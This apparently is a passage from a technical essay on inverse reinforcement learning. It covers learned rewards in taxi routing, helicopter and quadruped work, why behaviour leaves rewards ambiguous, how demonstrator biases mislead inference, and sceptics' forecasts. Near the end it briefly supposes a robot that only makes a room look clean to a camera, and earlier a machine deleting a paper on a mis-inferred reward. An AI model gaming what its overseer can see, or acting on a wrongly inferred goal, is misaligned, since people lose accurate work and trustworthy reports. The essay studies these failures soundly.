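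A comparison in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* bears more directly on the claim that rewards transfer better than policies. Ziebart and colleagues added the time of day, traffic reports and a separate cost for each road segment, and trained on 80% of the trips. Their model then matched 82.6% of the distance, while a model that predicted each turn from counts of earlier turns at the same junction matched about 62%. The gap was smaller at single junctions, where their model predicted 93.2% of turns correctly and the best model of the other type predicted 86.2%.

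They attributed this to a lack of data, since few drivers have gone from a particular junction to a particular destination before. Making the destinations more precise made the turn predictions worse. A cost per mile of highway, however, also applies to highways the driver has never used. This is good evidence for the transfer claim, at least when the comparison is with the copied policies of 2008, which were tables of counts. But the program predicted where people would drive, and no robot had to act on the reward the program had learned.

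### What the helicopter learned

The helicopter was the most impressive of the real robots and relied least on an inferred reward. Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, flew a model helicopter about 1.4 metres long through flips, rolls and "funnels", in which it flies sideways in a circle while steeply tilted. They reported the first autonomous flights of all four manoeuvres they tried. In one funnel, the helicopter completed twelve circuits with a typical position error of 1.5 metres. Expert pilots can sustain that for one or two circuits at most.

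The reward had 24 features, mainly squared errors in position, speed and orientation, and penalties on the controls. Abbeel and colleagues recorded a pilot flying the helicopter and ran the 2004 algorithm to find the weights, but the intermediate weights were often unsafe to fly, possibly because early estimates can be badly wrong. The first estimate for the vacuum robot made it drive back and forth forever, which was harmless, but a similar error may crash a helicopter.

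So they chose the weights by hand, raising or lowering the weights on the features where the helicopter differed most from the pilot. They described this as following the philosophy of the algorithm but not its strict form. For the flip, they spent about an hour finding weights that worked in simulation. The real helicopter then oscillated, which did not happen in the pilot's flips, so they increased the penalty for abrupt changes in the controls.

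Abbeel and colleagues also used flight data from the demonstrations to learn a model of how the helicopter would respond, which a planner needs. Five minutes of data was enough for the flips and rolls, but for the funnels they had to fly, relearn the model and fly again.

By 2010 the weights hardly mattered. *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) described a method that could teach the helicopter a new manoeuvre in less than an hour. A pilot flies the manoeuvre about ten times, and the researchers keep the best five or so attempts. The algorithm treats each attempt as a noisy version of the same intended path, flown faster in some places and slower in others. It lines the attempts up in time, estimates the intended path, and repeats both steps until the results converge. Simply averaging the attempts would not work, because the average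 of several flyable paths may be impossible to fly.

Lining up the attempts also showed where the general model of the helicopter was wrong. During some manoeuvres the model's error in vertical acceleration had reached three times the acceleration of gravity, and the researchers used the aligned data to correct the model at each point along the path. The reward, which came last, penalised departures from the intended path. Abbeel and colleagues found that a fairly wide range of such rewards worked, probably because the helicopter could fly the target path almost exactly.

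One can call this a learned reward, since a target path determines which positions are good, but it's a narrow one. In 2004 Abbeel and Ng noted that an earlier method for robot arms, which also penalised departures from a demonstrated path, suits only tasks where the aim is to reproduce the path. That is the aim in aerobatics, but not in driving in traffic or most housework.

People outside the project could easily have missed the distinction. Live Science's *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly* correctly reported that the robot learned by observing an expert, in what the team called "apprenticeship learning", but the 2004 paper on IRL had the same phrase in its title.

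### Footsteps on rough ground

The quadruped is a better example of a real robot with an inferred reward. Kolter, Abbeel and Ng published the work in 2008, and course slides on Abbeel and Ng's method, presented by Kathy Ge, outline it. The robot has to cross uneven terrain, and a full demonstration would be a long sequence of footsteps, each of which affects the next. To simplify the task, the researchers had the robot walk straight across a fairly easy board. A person then marked the best foothold near each footstep, about 20 labels in all, and the best path for the body.

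A two-level version of IRL used these labels to learn a reward over 25 features. The robot then received a height map of new terrain and planned a path across it. Nobody had marked footsteps on the test terrain, so the learned reward had to transfer to it. The slides describe a similar experiment with a car that learned to navigate one car park and was then tested in another. Depending on the demonstration, it drove neatly, drove sloppily or reversed freely.

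### Why the forecasts looked reasonable

By 2010, this work gave good reasons to expect more from IRL. It needed only short demonstrations, such as two minutes of driving, one path on a satellite image, or twenty marks on a board. Learned cost functions had beaten the available ways of copying actions directly on the maps and taxi routes, and they had worked on new terrain with the quadruped. Abbeel and Ng's method also had a proof about its performance, which behavioural cloning lacked at the time, according to slides on the method.

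Such a reader should have been more cautious, because the formal algorithm had failed on the helicopter, the machine that attracted the most attention. The feature lists were another reason for caution. People who understood each task had picked the features, 15 for the simulated car, 22 for the first taxi model, 24 for the first helicopter and 25 for the quadruped. Abbeel and Ng acknowledged this dependence and called for methods that would construct features automatically. In principle a designer could avoid choosing features by giving every combination of state and action its own, but then k, the number of features in their formula, becomes enormous, and so does the number of demonstrations needed.

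Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues (2006) made a start on learning features automatically in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*. They trained simple classifiers to build new features during maximum margin planning, and applied the method to outdoor and legged robots. Neural networks later did much of this feature building. Until then, IRL suited tasks with few features, such as choosing a road or placing a foot, whereas Russell's household robot needs many more.

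## Why does behaviour not settle what the reward is?

A person's behaviour rules out some reward functions but leaves many others. These can all fit the task she demonstrated yet imply different actions for a robot once something changes, which is why researchers call IRL ill-posed. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether the best way of controlling a system reveals the costs behind it. They note that Russell's 1998 paper had already pointed out the problem for IRL, so Russell, the main forecaster, knew about it from the start.

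### Which rewards fit a policy

Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards fit a given policy. Their result assumes a finite number of states, a reward that depends only on the state, and a learner that knows the whole policy π. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

- R is a column of numbers, one reward for each state.
- P_π is a square table of transition probabilities. Each row belongs to a state and gives the chance of each next state if the robot follows π.
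- P_a is the same table for a robot that takes action a everywhere.
- γ is the discount, I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), and ⁻¹ means the matrix inverse.
- "≥ 0" means that every entry in the resulting column is zero or more.

The proof, whose first steps are in lecture slides by Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, starts from the value of the policy. Let V be the column of discounted totals that the robot earns from each state under π. Each total is the reward now plus γ times the average total from the next state:

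V = R + γP_πV, so V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R

Suppose the robot takes action a for one step and then returns to π. Its expected return is R + γP_aV instead of R + γP_πV. A policy is optimal exactly when no such one-step departure increases the expected return in any state. R cancels because it depends only on the state, which leaves (P_π − P_a)V ≥ 0. Substituting for V gives the condition.

If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition holds for any policy. The robot receives no reward whatever it does, so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrated one. The same is true of any reward that gives all states the same number. Doubling a reward that satisfies the condition gives another that does, and so does adding two such rewards.

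### Three rooms and a gate

Solutions like the zero reward are easy to spot and reject, but sensible rewards that fit the same behaviour are harder to rule out. Suppose a vacuum robot starts in a hall, with a kitchen on the left and a bedroom on the right. It can go left or right, and it stays in whichever room it enters. At each step it earns points for the place it is in, with a discount factor of 0.9. Its owner always steers it left.

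The tables for "left" and "right" differ only in the row for the hall, where left leads to the kitchen and right to the bedroom. A robot that stays in a room forever earns ten times that room's points, so the condition becomes

10 × R(kitchen) − 10 × R(bedroom) ≥ 0

The demonstration therefore shows that the kitchen is worth at least as much as the bedroom. The hall's points have dropped out altogether.

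An owner who wants clean floors would steer this way because the kitchen is the dirtier room. So would an owner who doesn't care about the floors but doesn't want to wake somebody asleep in the bedroom. The table gives the robot's discounted total from the hall under each owner's reward. It also shows what happens if a child gate blocks the kitchen doorway, so that a robot that goes left stays in the hall.

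| Reward | Points for hall, kitchen, bedroom | Left, no gate | Left, with gate | Right, with or without gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean floors | 0, 2, 1 | 18 | 0 | 9 |
| Quiet bedroom | 0, 0, −1 | 0 | 0 | −9 |

Both rewards make left the best choice when there is no gate. The gate changes only one transition, but with it in place, a robot with the clean-floors reward should go and clean the bedroom, while a robot with the quiet-bedroom reward should stay in the hall. No number of extra demonstrations in the original flat would help, because the choice now depends on how the hall compares with the bedroom, and the owner never had to make that comparison there.

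Economists had met the same problem. Cao and colleagues cite Robert Lucas's 1976 critique, which held that people change their decision rules when conditions change, so a pattern fitted to their past behaviour poorly predicts what they will do under a new policy. Predicting that requires knowing the particular rewards they face.

### Reward shaping

The year before their paper on IRL, Ng and Russell had described, with Daishi Harada, a whole family of changes to a reward that leave the best policy alone. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, were studying reward shaping, which, as Klassen (2016), in slides on the paper, explains, gives a learning robot extra rewards as guidance. Their question was which extra rewards are safe. They let the designer pick any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add the discounted change in it to the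 reward for each move from s to s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, the additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. For example, the first step adds γΦ(s₁), and the second subtracts the same amount after discounting. Every policy's total from that start therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

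In the three rooms, let Φ be 20 for the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. Entering the kitchen then adds 18 points, and each step spent there subtracts 2, which cancels the 2 points from the clean-floors reward. The total for going left is still 18. One owner likes having the robot in the kitchen and another likes only to see it arrive, but nobody could tell them apart by watching them steer.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Without further knowledge of the task, any change to the reward other than adding a shaping term or multiplying by a positive number can make the best policy worse. In a single known task, many other changes are also harmless. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, quote a 2021 result that a reward fits the expert if and only if it is a shaping term minus a penalty of zero or more on each action the expert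 never takes. The penalties can be any size within the allowed range of rewards.

Shaping is also harmless in a new task, as long as the robot records the extra reward according to where it ends up. An algorithm that records rewards by state and action may instead learn "18 points for going left in the hall". With the gate in place, the robot would keep driving against it forever, collecting 18 points each time.

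Recording the destination prevents this failure but allows another. In the original flat, going left never ends in the hall, so any reward for that outcome would fit the behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts, Russell and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities for a state and action have changed, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can give any average reward for that state and action in the new task. The proof relies on rewards that depend on the next state, so it does not apply to rewards attached to states alone.

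### Rules for choosing one reward

Ng and Russell's own remedy was to prefer some of the rewards that fit the behaviour over others. According to The Gradient, they choose the reward that makes the expert's action beat the next best action by the widest margin, while limiting the size of the rewards and adding a penalty that pushes most states' rewards to zero. This method rules out the all-zero solution, unless the penalty is too strong, and linear programming can find the answer efficiently.

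If rewards in the three rooms must lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty is mild, the rule gives the kitchen 1, the bedroom −1 and the hall 0. With the gate up, the robot stays in the hall. That may be right, but the bedroom's negative reward comes from the rule, as the owner gave no sign of disliking the room. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, repeats a further criticism from 2010, that margin methods treat the demonstration as clearly the best option and require it to beat every alternative by a fixed amount.

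Maximum entropy IRL assumes that people make worse choices less often, so how often the owner picks each action indicates how much better one option is than another, as well as which is better. If she goes left nine times out of ten, the model's estimate of the kitchen's total reward is about 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9) higher than its estimate of the bedroom's. The hall's reward remains as uncertain as before.

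Cao and colleagues found every reward that fits such a person. They assume that the learner knows her exact choice probabilities π(a|s), the transition probabilities T, the discount and a number λ that sets how random she is. Then for any function v of the state, this reward fits:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states, and v is the person's value function. No other rewards fit the person's behaviour. With three rooms and two actions, there are six reward numbers to find, but the behaviour gives only one independent probability per room. Three numbers therefore remain undetermined, which is why v is free. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains this by noting that her choices depend only on differences in value between actions in the same state, so raising the value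 of all of them equally doesn't change her behaviour.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that state-action rewards stay ambiguous up to shaping however rich the data are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite tasks to very general ones, including those with continuous states and actions. The lecture note allows an exception when the reward depends only on the state and the transitions satisfy a further condition. Behaviour can then determine the reward up to a constant. The three-room example does not meet this condition, because the robot leaves the hall at once whatever it does.

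Some methods add a convention or a preference for simple rewards. *Efficient Inference* uses a normalisation that keeps one reward from each family of equivalent rewards, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for rewards with few non-zero entries or a simple matrix structure. Both help produce a unique answer, but that answer is right only if the person's wishes happen to be simple in the same way.

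In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) start with a prior, which gives each reward a probability before any demonstration, and update those probabilities using the expert's actions. Suppose the prior treats the three rooms alike and independently. Once the robot knows that the kitchen beats the bedroom, three orderings remain equally likely, and the bedroom beats the hall in only one of them. The robot is therefore two-thirds confident that it should stay out of the bedroom. A prior that assumes owners usually want every floor clean would give a different answer. With either prior, the robot has a measure of its uncertainty, which a single reward would not provide.

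### More settings, more experts, or a set of rewards

Watching the owner with the gate in place would show which reward she has, if that reward depends only on the room. More generally, Cao and colleagues prove that if two people share a reward but differ in their discounts or in the transitions they face, and the two tasks differ enough in a sense the paper defines, their behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. Adding a constant to the reward does not change behaviour, so behaviour cannot reveal the constant. A deadline can also make the reward identifiable, because a person acts differently with little time left than with plenty. These differences are enough if the reward does not change over time and the transitions meet certain conditions.

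This is the most substantial of the remedies, but it requires that both people want the same things, that the learner know how both settings work, and that the settings differ in the right way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that two environments still fail to identify the reward if shaping it by one potential in the first gives the same result as shaping it by another in the second. In the three-room example, a second owner with a different discount would not help, because the robot never returns to the hall.

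*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that passing this yes-or-no test on two settings is too weak a guarantee in practice, and replaces the test with a measure of degree. Each setting has a set of reward changes that behaviour in it cannot reveal. The paper treats these sets as planes in a high-dimensional space and measures the angles between them. The smallest angle is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward does not change behaviour in any setting. The larger the second-smallest angle, the better the inferred reward transfers to a new setting. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates two guarantees. If the second-smallest angle is large enough, the reward transfers to any dynamics. If all the angles between two settings are small, the reward transfers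 between them.

Instead of choosing one reward, Poiani and colleagues, among others, estimate the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. In the three rooms, these are the rewards that give the kitchen at least as many points as the bedroom. A robot that kept the whole set could work out that its rewards favour the same behaviour in the original flat but different behaviour once the gate is up, which would be a good time to ask the owner. It would first have to deal with the useless rewards in the set. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, note that constant rewards remain unless something is added to exclude them.

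Less skilled experts can shrink the set. Poiani and colleagues imagine a racing team that records its test drivers as well as its professionals. If the team knows that a test driver loses at most a certain amount by choosing differently, the action he took can't be much worse than the professional's. This works best when he behaves very differently and still does nearly as well. It requires a known limit on how bad he is, and for most people at home nobody has such a number. (Demonstrators whose mistakes are of unknown size make the reward more ambiguous still.)

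Skalse and colleagues also compared demonstrations with other kinds of evidence. In their model, a person's choices between short pieces of behaviour determine the reward completely, except for transitions that cannot happen. For example, one could ask the owner whether she would rather the robot spend a minute in the hall or the bedroom. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a person whose errors follow an exact formula, so it overstates what a real questionnaire would achieve. Even so, it suggests that asking people to compare options may be a better way to learn what they want than watching them work.

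### When the assumed discount is slightly wrong

All of these theorems assume that the learner has the right model of the person. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) found that nearly all the standard models are sensitive to a wrong discount or wrong transition probabilities. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), by the same researchers, shows that a model whose predictions don't change under potential shaping is not robust to any error in the discount, however small, in any task where actions affect what happens next. Studies of how people discount the future give a fairly wide range of figures, so some error is likely.

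In the three-room example, suppose the owner's discount is 0.91 and the learner assumes 0.90. A potential of 1,000 on the kitchen adds 900 points for arriving and subtracts 100 at each later step. At 0.90 these cancel exactly, so the learner treats the altered reward as equivalent to the original. At 0.91 they leave a loss of about 111 points, which far exceeds the clean-floors owner's preference for the kitchen, so the altered reward favours the bedroom. Because the potential can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny error in the discount can change which room the reward favours.

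No sensible algorithm would pick a potential of 1,000 without a reason, and a preference for small rewards would exclude it. These worst-case results show that IRL can fail even when given the behaviour and a nearly correct model, but they don't show that it usually fails.

### Do rewards still transfer better than policies?

Ng and Russell's claim about transfer holds for the true reward, but a robot has only an inferred one. More than one reward can fit the same behaviour, and whether the inferred reward transfers depends on which of them the algorithm happened to choose.

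Skalse and colleagues find that the ambiguity in demonstrations is harmless when the robot only needs the best policy for the same task in the same environment. This is consistent with Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, which never required the true reward. The theory is less reassuring when the robot must use the learned reward in a new task or environment. Experiments can also hide the ambiguity if they test the robot only where it was trained. Arora and Doshi sensibly recommend scoring an algorithm by how much value its policy loses under the true reward, but a robot with a completely wrong reward for the hall would still get a perfect score in the original flat.

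The guarantees cover larger changes only if the demonstrations come from settings that differ a good deal. Such demonstrations would also improve a copied policy, because a robot that had seen the owner steer both with and without the gate could copy what she did in each case. There is then less reason to infer a reward, even though the inferred reward is more trustworthy. None of these theorems compares an inferred reward with a copied policy, so only experiments can show which transfers better.

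The inferred reward did better in the taxi comparison, but Ziebart and colleagues had restricted it to features of the roads. A short list of features excludes most of the strange rewards in the theorems, because the designer has already decided what a person could care about. A neural network can represent many more reward functions, including strange ones, so the success of the early systems is weaker evidence that rewards learned without such a list will work.

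## What if the demonstrator makes mistakes?

Even a perfect demonstrator leaves the reward ambiguous, and real demonstrators make mistakes. Suppose an owner steers her vacuum robot round the living room every day but never sends it behind the sofa, because she wrongly thinks it is too wide to fit. She would like that strip of floor to be clean. An algorithm that assumes she always makes the best choice will infer that she doesn't care about the strip, or wants the robot to keep out of it. The robot will then leave the strip dirty, however well it plans.

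Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Russell's Berkeley centre, described the general problem in a 2018 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah*. If the algorithm assumes that a person's behaviour is optimal, it looks for a reward under which no other behaviour scores higher. A robot that maximises this reward can match the person but gets no extra reward for doing better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, call this a critical flaw of IRL and note that behavioural cloning has it too.

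A robot can sometimes outperform its teacher. Brown and colleagues cite a 2008 proof that this is possible if the designer already knows which features are good and which are bad. The Stanford helicopter outflew its pilots in some manoeuvres. Its 2010 algorithm combined several demonstrations, which helps when the errors differ from one to the next. That wouldn't correct the owner's mistake at the sofa, which is the same every day.

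### Mistakes at random

Many IRL algorithms allow for some mistakes by assuming that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, which means that she picks better actions more often, but not always. In state s she takes action a with probability

P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the discounted total reward she can expect if she takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over every action b she could take. The number β measures how reliable she is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she picks the best action almost every time.

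Suppose β is 1. If the owner wants the strip clean, sending the robot behind the sofa is worth 2 to her and leaving the strip is worth 1. Under the model, she sends the robot there 73% of the time and leaves the strip 27%. If she would rather save the time, the values swap, and so do the percentages.

An algorithm that starts with even odds between these two rewards can now learn from imperfect demonstrations. If she sends the robot behind the sofa on seven days out of ten, the algorithm puts the odds that she wants the strip clean at about 55 to 1 and treats the other three days as mistakes.

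### Mistakes that repeat

The owner in the example leaves the strip on all ten days, so the algorithm puts the odds that she doesn't want it cleaned at about 22,000 to 1. Every further demonstration raises the odds it gives to this wrong answer. In December 2020 Shah told the podcast host Daniel Filan that under a Boltzmann model, a person who repeats a mistake is like someone whose coin comes up tails every time. The algorithm will usually infer instead that the person meant to do it.

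In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. An algorithm that allows only for random errors can't distinguish a student who underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

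If the programmer knows which mistake people make, the algorithm can correct for it. Researchers have written versions of IRL that account for short-sightedness, risk aversion, mistaken beliefs about how the world works, and hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but on day 30 may take the $100. The danger is choosing the wrong correction. Shah and colleagues point out that an algorithm that assumed the student was a hyperbolic discounter might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A machine trying to help might then delete the paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

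A known bias can even make a person's preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie close to a hole. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her behavior doesn't show which one she prefers. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one, but the algorithm can infer her preference from this only if it knows that she is over-optimistic.

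Filan suggested that the Boltzmann model may be a sensible choice because it assumes very little and people can be wrong in so many ways. Shah mostly agreed. The model gives every action some probability and gives better actions more, which he thought were the important properties. But he expected it to need more data than a correct model of the person's biases, and probably to infer the wrong reward when the person's mistakes are systematic.

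Later theory supports the second worry. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises Skalse and Abate's result that the Boltzmann assumption leads to the right policies only if the person takes the best action more often than any other. The owner never takes the best action at the sofa. The paper also cites a 2023 finding that when actions vary continuously, as a steering angle does, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

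### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

If nobody knows which mistakes a person makes, perhaps an algorithm could work them out from the same behaviour. In 2018 Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot settle this. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever turns the reward into a policy π:

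p(R) = π

The planner contains all the person's skill, false beliefs and bad habits. The algorithm's only input is the person's policy, π, which Mindermann and Armstrong assume is known perfectly. Any reward can lead to π under some planner, because one can define a planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives.

All the explanations below fit an owner who never sends the robot behind the sofa.

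| Her planner | Her reward |
|---|---|
| Plans well but thinks the robot won't fit | Wants the strip clean |
| Plans perfectly | Doesn't want the robot behind the sofa |
| Does what she does, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
| Takes whichever action pays most at once | One point for each action she in fact takes |
| Always picks the action that pays least at once | Minus one point for each action she in fact takes |

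Shah gives a simpler example in the podcast. If he picks an apple over an orange, perhaps he likes apples, or perhaps he likes oranges and is extremely bad at getting what he wants.

Watching the person in more settings, such as a flat with a gate across the kitchen doorway, could reduce the ambiguity described in the last section. It doesn't necessarily help when she may be making mistakes, because a strange enough planner can account for her behaviour in every flat. The robot could also do badly as a result. Whatever policy it follows, there is a reward under which its shortfall is at least half of the worst possible.

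Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Running a planner on its reward produces the behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each of the last three rows of the table needs only a line or two of code on top of a program for the behaviour, so each is about as simple as an explanation can be. It also takes about a line to reverse the sign of the true reward and give the person a planner that minimises reward instead of maximising it. A preference for simplicity therefore hardly distinguishes what she wants from its opposite.

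The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. Mindermann and Armstrong mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of the planner would have to include such details. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them.

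This last part is a conjecture, as Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge, and the rest depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character, but they would have to solve the problem first to know which explanation to give the short code.

### The reply from everyday life

People work out one another's goals all the time, and often agree about them. A guest who saw the owner steer round the sofa might guess that she thinks the robot won't fit. Mindermann and Armstrong accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set of them would be sufficient when combined with enough data. On this reading, the theorem implies that programmers must supply some assumptions, which is a much weaker conclusion than that IRL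 can't work.

In 2018, Shah suggested some assumptions about how people's actions relate to what they want. People usually choose well when the consequences of an action are obvious, and less well as a task gets more complicated. He also thought that people work out what someone else wants by asking what they themselves would have to want to act that way. This works because people think in similar ways, and he had noticed it working less well between India and the United States. A robot can't use itself as a model of a person, so a programmer has to write the assumptions down or find a way for the robot to learn them.

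Shah and colleagues tried the second approach. They simulated people in a maze-like grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Some of the simulated people were hyperbolic discounters, some were short-sighted, and some were over- or underconfident that their moves would succeed. Each type, and an optimal planner, also came in a version with Boltzmann noise, which made twelve in all. A neural network played the part of the planner, and the researchers tried two assumptions:

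- The algorithm knows the rewards in some tasks. It trained the network on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then used the trained network to infer the rewards behind another 1,000.
- The person is close to optimal. The algorithm first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same network to imitate either an optimal planner or a Boltzmann-rational one, without adjusting it to the person. Each score is the share of the available reward that a perfect planner collects when it uses the inferred reward.

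| Simulated person | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann-rational | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, person near optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| Optimal, with noise | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Discounter who ignores future temptation, with noise | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |

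Without either assumption, the average was 2.6%, about what a random reward would earn, as expected from the theorem. Learning the planner beat both fixed models on average under either assumption, so usable assumptions exist, at least for simulated people in a small grid.

However, the network was a poor planner. When Shah and colleagues used an exact planning algorithm instead, with an optimal demonstrator, the score rose to 98.1%. They concluded that the loss from using a network was much larger than the gain from learning the biases.

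The test also made systematic mistakes fairly easy to cope with. The exact algorithm, which made no allowance for bias, still scored 96% to 99% on the discounting, overconfident and underconfident people, and 87.5% on the short-sighted ones, when their behaviour had no noise. Shah told Filan that the score depended mostly on finding the most valuable square, which a biased person still reveals by eventually reaching it. Adding noise to the optimal person's behaviour reduced the exact algorithm's score to 8.7%. Most of the learned planners' gain over assuming optimality therefore came from handling random errors, which the Boltzmann model was designed to do. The results for the noisy discounters are the best evidence that learning a bias can help.

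Schwarzer and colleagues later dropped the planner and trained a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples with known rewards. They report nearly the highest possible score on the 2019 test, and good results on simulated robot-arm tasks, even from very bad demonstrations. The method requires that the robot's users make the same sorts of mistakes as the demonstrators in the training data, and that somebody knows the rewards for the training tasks. Filan mentioned a way to meet the second requirement, taken from economics, which is to pay people in lottery tickets, because two tickets are worth exactly twice as much to them as one. That may work in a laboratory, but it is hard to see how it would capture what a household wants done with its floors.

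### What the sceptics expected

The best-known sceptical forecast predates most of this work. In 2015 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published an essay, "The easy goal inference problem is still hard". In the "easy" problem, an algorithm has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in any circumstances, and it has to find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. Christiano thought this problem was still wide open.

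Christiano argued that IRL can improve on imitation only with a model of the demonstrator's errors, which he called "the main affair". A perfectly accurate model of the demonstrator predicts her mistakes too, so a machine that follows it will copy them and do no better than she does. The error model identifies which parts of her behaviour to discard. Ordinary machine learning can't supply this information, because training rewards accurate predictions, and those require modelling both the good and the bad parts of her behaviour.

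Christiano expected IRL to work in narrow domains where people are roughly rational, such as driving. He thought it probably couldn't work for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies. He also expected ordinary progress in AI to produce machines that predict people fairly well and match experts by imitating them. Yet he called learning goals from users a particularly promising approach to AI safety, partly because researchers could start building such systems right away. A household robot's tasks are more like driving than designing a city, so his essay is a weak argument against using IRL for robots.

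Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans wrote in February 2017 about what happens when IRL uses a wrong model of the person. Shah and colleagues cite them for the warning that a wrong assumption about someone's mistakes can make a machine perform arbitrarily badly. Long plans are especially risky. Suppose a student revises for 29 days and takes an exam on the thirtieth. A model in which she simply enjoys revising predicts 29 of the 30 days correctly. A model that includes the exam but is slightly wrong about how she plans may predict fewer days correctly, in which case an algorithm that selects only for predictive accuracy will choose the first model. Steinhardt and Evans still considered IRL promising overall.

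In the podcast of 18 December 2018, when he already had results from the grid experiments, Shah said he had become less optimistic about IRL and wasn't sure how to get round the problem of biases. But he did not say that it would never work, and he thought it reasonable to expect algorithms to become as good as people at inferring goals. He considered it settled that nobody should infer a utility function once and have a powerful machine pursue it forever. He was more hopeful about using an inferred reward for the time being, with the machine checking back with people.

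Two years later he told Filan that he was not at all convinced the 2019 paper would matter for making very general AI systems safe. Asked how a helpful system would design a city, he imagined it reading books, surveying future residents and checking its plans with the person in charge. He thought watching people do the task would make up much less than a fifth of the system's work.

### Why a comparison asks less of a person

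To give a good demonstration, a person has to know what she wants, understand how the robot and the room behave, make a plan and carry it out. A mistake at any of these stages ends up in the data. To compare two finished attempts, she mainly needs to know what she wants and see what happened. If the owner watches one recording of the robot cleaning behind the sofa and another where it doesn't, she will choose the first, even if she is still wrong about the robot's width.

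Researchers usually fit a reward to such choices with a formula that Brown and colleagues trace to older statistical models of preference. If attempts A and B have total rewards R(A) and R(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

With totals of 5 and 3, she should choose A about 88% of the time. This is the Boltzmann model applied to two whole attempts instead of to actions. It still assumes that errors are random, but the decision is easier. It also rules out the all-zero reward, which predicts a 50% chance for every pair and so can't explain why one attempt ranks above another. A systematic error of judgment would still cause trouble. For example, if the camera never shows the floor behind the sofa, the owner may prefer a robot that only makes the room look clean.

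In 2017 Christiano and others published an algorithm that learned to play Atari video games in this way. According to Brown and colleagues, people compared pairs of attempts while the program was still learning, and it needed thousands of these comparisons. The people did not have to play the games themselves.

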